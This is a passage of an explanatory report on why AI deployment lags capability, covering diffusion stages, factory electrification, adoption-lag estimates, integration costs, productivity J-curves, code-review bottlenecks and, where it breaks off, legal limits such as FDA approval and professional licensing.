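# Organisational and regulatory frictions to AI deployment before and after superintelligence

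## What are deployment frictions, and why do new technologies spread slowly?

Deployment frictions are obstacles, other than an artificial intelligence (AI) system's lack of ability, that delay or prevent its use where it would be useful. A hospital may own software that reads scans well but leave it unused because it does not connect to the patient records, nobody has settled who signs the report, or a regulator has not yet permitted it. Economists have studied similar obstacles for decades in the spread of older technologies such as electric power, the telephone and the personal computer.

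Writers on this subject use several terms loosely, so this section defines them. Capability is what an AI system can do when people let it try and give it what it needs. Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or agency to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy, including the changes in work that make the technology productive. A company that buys a chatbot licence for every employee has adopted the chatbot, but if the employees work as they did before, there has been little diffusion.

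Friction is also different from missing capability. If a law firm rejects a research tool because the tool invents court cases, the obstacle is missing capability. If the citations are sound but the firm still spends a year agreeing terms of use with its insurer and clients, that year is friction. Real cases are rarely this clear, and much of the dispute over the pace of AI deployment is about which of the two is causing the delay.

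Finally, AI systems differ in strength. A weak system here means one that still needs people to direct it, check it or fit it into the work. A superintelligent system would outperform the best human experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

### From invention to diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They base their argument on dividing the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises them, invention produces new methods, such as a new way of training a model, and innovation turns methods into useful products. During adoption, people and firms choose those products. During diffusion, processes, organisations, laws and norms change to support that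 choice.

In an example from the legal-scholarship journal Jotwell, building the next large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce and analyse language) is invention, and using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation. Many law firms then have to adopt the tool, and presumably change how they staff and bill their cases.

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, attached an example, a yardstick and some speed limits to each stage:

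| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Herding of researchers around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
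| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change, laws and norms |

Each stage has different limits, so progress can be fast at one and slow at the next. A developer can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of users almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, argues that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" to mean only that release. In its example from 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on any given day, nearly a year after OpenAI had given them access. The obstacle was having to choose the model from a menu, and use rose sharply once OpenAI made the software choose automatically.

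The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess after about three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took two decades because developers had to test each version on real roads. When a system can only learn from use, slow adoption also slows improvements in its capability, which makes it harder to distinguish friction from missing ability.

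### Four kinds of friction

Integration costs are the one-off expense of connecting an AI system to an organisation's data, software, checks and working routines. For example, OpenAI employs engineers who work on site with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to set up an existing model to give personalised advice on pesticide use.

Organisational inertia is an organisation's tendency to keep its structure, routines and division of authority after better ones become possible. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise are now clear.

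Legal barriers are the rules, licences and liabilities that forbid a use or make it risky. A doctor can let software transcribe dictated notes without much worry, but one who handed a diagnosis to a chatbot would have to consider malpractice liability and professional codes. Medical device regulation also constrains the software itself.

Physical processes, such as crops growing and concrete curing, also cause delays. To learn whether a drug prevents relapse over two years, researchers must follow patients for two years, however quickly anyone can design the drug or analyse the results.

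Even if a legislature repealed every rule on medicines, learning whether the drug worked would still take two years of observation. Repeal would remove the regulator's queue and let a company sell the drug without that knowledge. People often count the two years as red tape because the law requires the trial, and because the time from discovery to approval includes the observation along with the paperwork and the queue.

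The boundary between legal and physical limits is not entirely sharp, because the law decides how much evidence is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor add a limit that falls between the two. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy can require experiments on people, and they think societies probably will not, and should not, let such experiments increase quickly for the sake of AI development. A society could revise that judgement about acceptable risk. The distinction still matters for policy, because reform can remove redundant forms and money can pay for integration, but neither shortens the wait to see whether patients relapse.

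### The electric motor in the factory

The standard historical example of slow diffusion is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David brought it into the debate about computers with a 1990 paper comparing them to the dynamo. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) had already reconstructed the engineering in detail.

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were running. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

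Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For years afterwards, owners mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, motors sat in the basement beside the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Replacing engines this way brought little benefit. Even when factories used a better arrangement, with each motor turning a short shaft for one group of machines, they typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25%, and fuel made up only roughly 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost.

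The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes anywhere in the building. Roofs could be lighter. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts at an engineering society and may well flatter the technology. Even so, the benefit was public knowledge by 1901, and the national figures hardly registered it for another two decades:

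| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Drive capacity per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 75 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 76 |
| 1919 | ahead of steam by 1920 | 187 | 71 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 96 |

Output per hour rose by about 12% between 1909 and 1919, while motors were overtaking steam, and by about 72% in the following decade. Over the longer run, Devine puts its growth at 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% after. Giving each machine its own motor (unit drive) often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing motors, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak load rather than the average load of a group. Capacity per unit of capital (right-hand column) had been nearly flat since 1889 but jumped in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were then switching to individual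 motors.

David argued in 1990 that owners waited because their buildings, designed around shafts, were still serviceable and scrapping them early did not pay. Unit drive also usually cost more to install than group drive, and Devine found engineers defending group drive as late as 1926. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David wanted to explain why. In a later defence of his explanation, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argued that general purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, raise productivity only after new facilities and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law and regulation are in place.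 This, he said, typically takes decades. Measured productivity may even dip while firms make the investments, a pattern economists now call the productivity J-curve.

The parallel has limits. David considered two rival explanations of the computer puzzle, that the statistics missed real gains and that enthusiasts had oversold the machines. Flat productivity figures are consistent with both of these as well as with his own explanation. He also warned that the eventual surge is not guaranteed, since some of the investment goes into blind alleys. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, by David and Wright, does not give a purely technological explanation of the 1920s surge, and it compares American electrification with the British experience. Motors were probably necessary for the surge, but we cannot tell from the timing alone how much of it they caused.

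### Have the delays shortened?

One case, chosen because its ending is known, cannot establish a general rule. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn looked for one in data on 15 technologies across 166 countries and two centuries. They estimated an adoption lag for each pair of country and technology, meaning the years between the invention and its adoption in that country. Adoption dates are rarely on record, so they inferred them from the shape of each country's usage curve. In simplified form the curve is

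y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of a technology's use, t the year, τ the year of invention and D the lag. The logarithmic term climbs steeply just after adoption and then flattens, so a curve that is still bending sharply implies a recent start. For steam and motor ships the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

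*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates an average adoption lag of 45 years. The working version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35, and finds that differences between technologies explain far more of the variation than differences between countries. Its estimates are rougher than the average suggests, because nearly a third of the 1,278 technology-country pairs produced implausible adoption dates, more than ten years before the invention itself, and Comin and Hobijn dropped them.

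The lags have shortened. In the 2008 estimates, the average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the internet did not start the decline. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer World Intellectual Property Organization study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the method to 31 technologies. The average lag is 41 years, with 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

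Extrapolating this trend to estimate a lag for AI would be a mistake. Fourth-generation mobile networks have a lag of only 2 years in the newer study, but its data measure how many people live within reach of a signal, which is closer to release than to use. Solar power has a lag of 56 years and electric cars 37, counting from a laboratory cell in 1954 and a prototype in 1973. Early versions of both were costly and limited, so these lags reflect a good deal of missing capability as well as friction. Lags also don't measure how intensively a technology is used after it arrives. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, and among inventions from before 1990, the gap was wider for more recent ones.

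AI software travels over networks and devices that are already in place, so its arrival lag in most countries is close to zero. Any remaining delay must come later, in the reorganisation of work, which took factory owners a generation when they adopted electric motors. The remaining questions are how frictions operate inside firms, regulated professions and governments, whether economic forecasts underweight them, and whether they change as AI systems become more capable. The history of factory electrification is least informative on the last question. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. Second Thoughts raises the opposite possibility, that a sufficiently flexible AI could adapt itself to the job, which no electric motor could do. If so, a superintelligent system might avoid some of the frictions that slow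 a weaker one, while others would slow it just as much or more.

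## Why does fitting AI into an organisation cost more than buying it?

Access to a strong AI model is cheap compared with an employee's wages and gets cheaper every year. The larger expense usually comes after the purchase, when an organisation has to connect the model to its records, decide who checks the output and change the work around it. Even for a single repetitive task, that expense can determine whether AI is worth using.

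### The sums for one task

Giving a task to AI pays if

years of use × tasks per year × (cost by hand − AI running cost − expected cost of extra errors) > integration cost

Extra errors are mistakes the AI makes that a person would have avoided. Their expected cost per task is how often they happen multiplied by the average cost of fixing one. The savings on the left grow with the number of tasks, but the integration cost mostly does not, because a firm has to connect the software to its database only once, however many cases it handles.

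Suppose a hypothetical insurer handles 50,000 claims a year. A clerk costs $6 per claim, while the AI costs $0.20 plus an average of $1.50 for its extra errors. The AI saves the insurer $4.30 per claim, or $215,000 a year. If integration costs $600,000, the insurer recovers that money in about 2.8 years. A smaller insurer with 5,000 claims a year and the same integration cost would save only $21,500 a year and need about 28 years.

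| Situation | Payback with 50,000 claims a year | Payback with 5,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| The model is free | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| The model is free and makes no extra errors | 2 years | 20 years |
| Integration costs a tenth as much | about 3 months | 2.8 years |

A free model would barely help the smaller insurer. Even if the model also made no mistakes, the firm would need 20 years to recover the cost of integrating it, because it cannot save more than the $30,000 a year it now spends on clerks. Cutting the integration cost tenfold would give the small firm the same payback period the large one started with.

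The example may slightly overstate small firms' disadvantage, since their systems may be simpler to connect. But it is consistent with larger firms adopting AI first, which *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of the few robust facts about early AI use across countries and industries. Large firms differ in other ways too, so volume is probably only part of the reason.

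*Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), an MIT study by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, was an early attempt to do this calculation for real jobs. It examined which tasks would be cheaper to automate with computer vision (software that interprets images), whereas earlier work had mostly examined which tasks AI could perform. According to the summary in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), by Yu, Fleming and colleagues, most possible uses would not save money if each firm had to build its own model.

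Costs also vary widely between jobs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) rates more than 420 visual job tasks by how many separate judgements each needs and how many possible answers each judgement has. One task needs 20 judgements with two possible answers each. A system that helps zoologists classify animals makes only one judgement, but must distinguish 500 species. The ratings are rough because the first estimates came from ChatGPT.

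The 2024 result is partly out of date, because general-purpose models can now interpret many images without special training and fewer firms need to build their own. Firms still have to connect the model to the inspection line or the claims file, and work out what happens when it is wrong.

### When waiting is sensible

A firm that could profit from AI today may do better by installing it next year. An obvious reason to wait would be that AI is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the fall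 at about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

These are running costs, however, which hardly matter to the insurers. A 13-fold fall would take the AI's price from 20 cents a claim to under 2 cents. That would add about $9,000 a year to the large insurer's savings of $215,000. The insurer also doesn't need to wait for lower prices, since it can install the AI now and still benefit when prices fall.

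Leaving interest aside, waiting a year pays if the cost of integration will fall by more than the savings the firm gives up in that year. The large insurer gives up $215,000, so it should wait only if the $600,000 cost will fall by more than a third. The small insurer gives up $21,500, so a fall of 4% would be enough. Firms with the least to gain from AI therefore have the strongest reason to wait, and they can be right to do so for years.

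We know much less about how fast integration costs are falling than about the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Stronger models can write connecting software and make sense of untidy documents, which should reduce some of these costs. They may do less to reduce the time managers spend agreeing who is responsible for what. A firm that installs AI early also risks choosing the wrong supplier. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, warns that a firm may be tied to a platform that no longer suits it six months or a year later.

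Uncertainty about harm is another reason for delay. Yu and colleagues describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which nobody yet knows whether a new technology will cause a disaster. If every sector adopts it at once and the disaster comes, many cannot escape. Gradual adoption lets everyone learn from the first users, and it speeds up the longer no disaster occurs. In the model, adoption should be slower when the technology is growing faster and the possible damage is larger, and Yu and colleagues think both are true of AI.

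But people learn to use AI well mostly by using it, so a firm that delays installing it also delays that learning. Simple calculations of when to install AI leave out this drawback.

### The whole organisation

The formula treats the rest of the firm as fixed, and most trials of AI do something similar. The economist Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that in many of these trials, researchers tell participants to use the tool and train them to apply it. A firm has to arrange the training itself and persuade people to take part.

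The organisation also has to change the steps around the task. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* gives the example of a job with ten equally long steps. If AI doubles a worker's speed on one step, the whole job still takes 95% as long as before. Customers may therefore notice almost no improvement, even if the worker accurately reports a large one.

Economists use the term "co-invention" for the work of making a general tool useful to a particular firm. Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein documented it for business computing in 1996. They found that tools on the market could not easily reduce the effort, because it depended on knowledge of the user's own processes and data. They also found that the effort rose with the complexity and peculiarity of the application. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) applies the idea to the consulting firm KPMG, which in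 2025 bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP to help move clients' systems to new software. KPMG trained no model, and its competitors could buy the same assistant. The work was in deciding which of three million internal documents to give it. Afterwards, coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day.

Companies rarely record this kind of work as an investment in their accounts, even though it can benefit them for years. This omission underlies the productivity J-curve, the dip and later rise in measured productivity described in the previous section. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2020) models how the omission distorts national statistics.

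In a hypothetical firm, 100 people make 100 units a year. The firm then moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around AI, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics leave out the new asset the workforce is also producing, the redesigned process. Two years later, all 100 people are back to making units and produce 110. The statistics now overstate the productivity gain, because some of the extra output is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

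In simplified form,

true productivity growth ≈ measured growth + a × (growth of uncounted investment) − b × (growth of the uncounted stock)

where a is the uncounted investment's weight in output and b is the weight of the accumulated stock among the inputs. Early on, firms rapidly increase their investment but have built up little stock, so the first correction dominates and official figures are too low. Later the stock is large and new investment levels off, so the figures are too high.

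Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's 2018 working paper of the same name estimated the effect for investment tied to research, software and computer hardware. Their adjusted measure of total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined, was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. Software accounted for much of the difference. AI's effect was still small then, but growing.

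### What happened in American factories

In this accounting, the early dip is largely an illusion, because the firm has given up some output today for an asset that nobody measures. McElheran and colleagues tested whether companies really do perform worse for a while after they adopt AI.

McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau, which asked factories in 2021 about their use of AI in tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. This was before ChatGPT, so the technologies were mostly the likes of machine vision and prediction using machine learning. About 23% of plants used some form of AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index and used three methods to compare it with each plant's performance.

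The simplest comparison adjusted for size, industry, equipment, management and other digital technology. Plants one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between plants) higher on the AI index had total factor productivity 1.33% lower. In a separate comparison, which tracked about 55,000 manufacturing firms against their own past from 2012 to 2017, the loss was around 2%.

McElheran and colleagues' remaining estimate is far larger, a productivity loss of 44% for a one-standard-deviation rise in the index. Better-run plants may be quicker to adopt AI, which would hide some of its costs. To get around this, they looked for something that affected AI use but had no direct effect on performance, and chose whether the plant manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Managers who did not name it used more AI. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI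 depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were also much less likely than average to have digitised most of their information.

The 44% figure is uncertain because a manager who overrates the plant's AI skills may also overrate other things, and run the plant worse as a result. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in two groups where expertise made no difference to AI use: job shops, which make small custom batches, and firms with a single plant. Managers' answers had no clear link with productivity in those groups, which eases the concern but doesn't rule it out. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size because all three methods gave the same direction.

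Several other changes suggest that the losses were real. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, which managers often keep as a buffer when they don't trust a process to run smoothly. They also bought more robots and employed fewer people in the short run.

Plants at least 25 years old did worst. Many dropped management practices that had served them well, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this could explain about half of the productivity loss at older plants. If they are right, part of the cost of adopting AI in an old organisation comes from losing useful practices it already had.

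The recovery also shows up in data on firms' growth. Firms that used AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years in employment, sales and output per worker. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. But this comparison includes only firms that survived until 2021, so it can't be used to estimate a firm's chances of getting through the dip.

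Large American companies show a weaker version of the pattern. Yu and colleagues used a language model to grade the AI use described in the annual reports of S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2025, on a scale from no current use to deep integration. Profit margins followed a J-curve along the scale, but revenue per employee was not significantly associated with AI use. Yu and colleagues report associations and don't claim that AI caused them.

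The J-curve also affects how to read reports of failed AI projects. A widely quoted 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA led to headlines that 95% of corporate AI projects fail. Nielsen objects that the report counted a project as successful only if it demonstrably affected profit within about six months, although large technology changes routinely take 12 to 18 months to show their value. A good investment would therefore often look like a failure at six months.

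### Queues for review

What happens inside a firm is easiest to see in software development, because programmers' tools record who did what and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

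The company sold software, already encouraged AI use and did not limit spending on AI tools, so conditions were about as favourable as they could be. Even so, output per developer barely changed when the order came, and approached double only in the tenth month.

He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they began using AI, relative to coworkers whose use had not changed. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the gain then grew with practice. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Some alternative methods gave smaller average effects, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the size of the gain is less certain than its gradual growth.

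Running costs grew too. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Prices for a given level of performance fell throughout, but developers used the tool far more.

Most of the improvement came in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain might have been due to chance. The contrast resembles the one between young and old factories, but the code's age may not fully explain it, because the newer code also used more modern technology.

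The faster writing created a queue at the next step. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to software:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
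| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance than comparable ones. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years. So we cannot yet tell whether the company removed a wasteful delay or a useful check. He and colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, rather than skip reviews under pressure.

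AI reviewers alone may not clear the backlog of code awaiting review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of roughly a thousand developers, did not find that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of coping with the extra volume of code. The interviews suggested that overloaded teams are the ones that turn to AI reviewers, so the survey cannot show how much these tools help.

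Accepted code faces further delays before it becomes a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Downloads did not rise to match. A firm that counted only code could therefore overestimate how much AI had raised its output.

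### Authority, self-interest and unwritten knowledge

The people who buy AI are often not the ones who decide whether to use it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool, but each doctor still decides whether to consult it. The doctor bears some of the risk and may get more work, while the hospital gets much of the benefit.

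Several interviewees worried about having to answer for an error they could not explain. One said that when a person makes a mistake, it is possible to show that they skipped a step, but an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain. Others disliked tools that give a single recommendation and preferred chatbots that could answer questions, because doctors are used to discussing difficult cases with colleagues. Attitudes generally improved with experience and support from employers. The study included only 16 interviews, so it can identify these concerns but not how common they are.

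Authority within management can be just as divided. In a large organisation, a new use of AI may need agreement from the business unit, the technology department, the lawyers and the security team, any of whom can stop it. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that banks are holding back on major changes because they fear being hacked or having to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer did not want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners says that people who think they might be liable are stopping the work.

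Managers may also want to protect their own jobs. If AI lets one department do the work of two, one department head loses a job. Employees who find a way to do half their work with AI have little reason to announce it if they expect the firm to respond by cutting staff. Nielsen notes that many people use AI at work without telling their employers, so colleagues never learn which methods worked. Resistance is common enough that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth in its filing to sell shares to the public.

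Even willing organisations may not have their information in a form that AI can use. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations. Individual staff members were using AI, but their organisations had not made it part of how they worked. The reasons included inertia, ethical concerns, scattered data, a lack of in-house experts and dependence on outside suppliers. Charities have often kept records across spreadsheets, emails and paper, partly because donors prefer not to pay for overheads. An AI system can search such records only after someone has found them and given it access.

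Some of the most useful knowledge was never written down. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*. The results were disappointing, and a Ford vice-president said the company had wrongly assumed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car. Ford rehired experienced engineers to train the systems and teach younger staff, and it later returned to the top of a well-known ranking of vehicle quality. The engineers probably knew which departures from the written requirements mattered.

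Ford's organisation and its software both contributed to this. The systems performed badly because they lacked information that people in the company had. A more capable system might have prompted staff for it, or learned it from the pattern of defects. But it would still have needed people to supply the answers or the data, and Ford had been trying to do without those people.

### Discovering where AI is useful

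Firms also have to work out what to use AI for. In the 2021 factory survey, 28% of plant managers gave difficulty finding uses as a reason for not adopting AI or delaying it. Only cost was a more common reason, at 43%. Another 12% cited lack of expertise, 9% cited employees' attitudes, and about 1% cited uncertainty over regulations or industry standards.

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups to test how much the "mapping problem" matters. This is their term for finding out where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. All the startups joined the same online programme for about three months. Each received roughly $25,000 in credits for AI services, access to leading models and three hours of technical training a week.

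The researchers varied only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. Firms randomly assigned to the treatment group studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. One example was a business that helps firms collect payments. Clerks normally do this work by moving information by hand between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites, but the business had built an AI system that did the whole sequence and left the exceptions to people. The control group studied standard startup methods, such as how to identify customers and test ideas.

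Treated firms found 44% more uses for AI, an average of 8.8 compared with 6.1 in the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour did not change.

Because both groups had the same tools and training, the experiment is good evidence that not knowing where to apply AI was holding these firms back. However, the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup gained much less than the average. Many also started with very little revenue. One participant went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, which is impressive for a new company but would be negligible for an established one.

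The result may not transfer well to large organisations either. The median startup had four people, so its founders could try a new way of working the day after a workshop, without asking a legal department or disrupting thousands of colleagues. A large firm would have much more work to do after the same hour of advice. But it also has more places where AI might help and more money at stake in each, so the information could be worth more there.

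### Buying help, or starting afresh

Managers' simplest response to slow adoption is to order people to speed up. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the order itself had little immediate effect, although it probably encouraged developers to start using the tools. A recruiter told Peck that some boards go further, replacing 20 to 30% of their companies' senior executives because those executives cannot lead the change. Recruiters earn money from such replacements, and no results are available yet.

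Other firms bring in outsiders to do the integration work. OpenAI, for example, places engineers with customers such as John Deere, as the previous section described. In the claims example, a supplier that has already connected 20 insurers should be able to connect the next one for less, which would help small insurers most. But on-site engineers are expensive, so suppliers are likely to start with large customers, for whom integration was already worth the cost.

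How far the cost can fall depends on how much of the work is the same from one client to the next. Linking a common type of database is similar everywhere, but choosing among KPMG's three million documents was specific to that firm, and Bresnahan and Greenstein's findings suggest that standard solutions don't suit such work well. The organisations that Ali and colleagues studied also named dependence on outside suppliers among their barriers to adoption.

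Demand for help is strong. Hornby told Peck that AlixPartners is getting an influx of work from companies trying to decide what to do with AI. That demand confirms that firms find the change difficult, but it is weak evidence of whether the help works. Cases such as KPMG's report improvements but have no comparison group. A convincing test of on-site engineers would resemble the startup experiment, in that some clients would get the engineers with the software and others only the software.

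The factory data offer some indirect support for the idea of reusing what others have learned. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had about 40% higher output per worker because their companies used it elsewhere. This estimate comes from the same kind of method as the 44% loss, so it calls for the same caution. If it is even roughly right, a company with many sites can suffer the dip at one and benefit at the rest.

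A more radical solution is to build a new firm around AI from the start. A new firm has no old software to connect, no established routines to lose and no department heads protecting their authority. The available evidence supports this approach. Younger manufacturers suffered smaller losses from AI than older ones, and those aiming to grow by entering new markets also did better. The startup experiment suggests that new firms can gain quickly once they know where to use AI.

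Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (May 2026) put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public firms. These figures are weak evidence about firms built around AI in general, because both companies sell AI and spend heavily on computing, which revenue per employee doesn't account for.

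New firms must also find customers, earn trust and, in some industries, obtain licences, all of which established firms have already done. An insurer founded this year could design its claims process around AI without spending $600,000 on connecting old systems, but it would have no claims to process until people bought its policies. Replacing old firms with new ones may therefore spread AI reliably but not quickly.

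Finally, AI systems may come to need less fitting in. A new employee arrives without knowing the firm's software, customers or unwritten rules, and learns them by asking questions and watching others. If an AI system could do the same, much of the integration cost would become closer to the cost of ordinary training. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest available, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. For now, someone still has to prepare work for the AI and check its output.

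## How do laws, licences and liability limit AI in regulated work?

In some kinds of work, a person must check or approve an AI system's output even if the organisation would rather skip this step. Only about 1% of the American factory managers in the 2021 survey cited uncertainty over rules as a reason for delaying AI. But a factory can install an inspection camera without the outside approval that a hospital, bank, law firm or taxi company often needs for such a change.

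### Four legal mechanisms

The law delays the use of AI in four main ways, which differ in who makes the decision and what might change it.

| Mechanism | Who decides | What evidence counts | How long it takes | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A regulator, before use | Tests of one product for a stated purpose | Months for a routine medical device, years for driverless taxis | The maker may need a new approval |
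| Work reserved for licensed people | Legislatures, professional boards, courts | A person's training and exams | Until someone changes the law | A person must still do or sign the work |
| Liability for harm | Courts and insurers, mostly after use | Whether someone was careless or a product was defective | Often years for a ruling | No permission needed, but new faults can bring new claims |
| Differing rules | Each state or country separately | Varies from place to place | As long as the slowest place a company wants to serve | The company repeats the process wherever the rules require it |

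Under prior approval, nobody may use a product or practice until an authority has permitted it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, reviews most medical AI through a route called 510(k). The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, often by testing it on scans from past patients. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker spends answering its questions. AI has still reached hospitals under this system. The FDA's public list of AI devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and most of them help to read medical images.

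Updates are a bigger problem, because an approval covers only the version that the FDA examined. A change that could significantly affect safety traditionally needs a new application, which suits a scanner better than software that its maker could improve every month. In December 2022 Congress let makers submit a plan of future changes, along with the tests each change must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. But the maker has to describe the changes in advance, so a plan helps much more with retraining scan-reading software on new data than with replacing it with a different kind of model.

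Rules that reserve work for licensed people are less flexible. American states generally let only licensed clinicians prescribe medicines and only licensed lawyers represent clients. Boards and courts ask candidates for degrees and exam results, and software has no way to apply, so better test scores do not bring it closer to a licence. These rules also limit how fast the work can be done, because a person must sign it. If a doctor needs two minutes to check a prescription renewal that software prepared in two seconds, they can approve about 30 an hour however good the software becomes.

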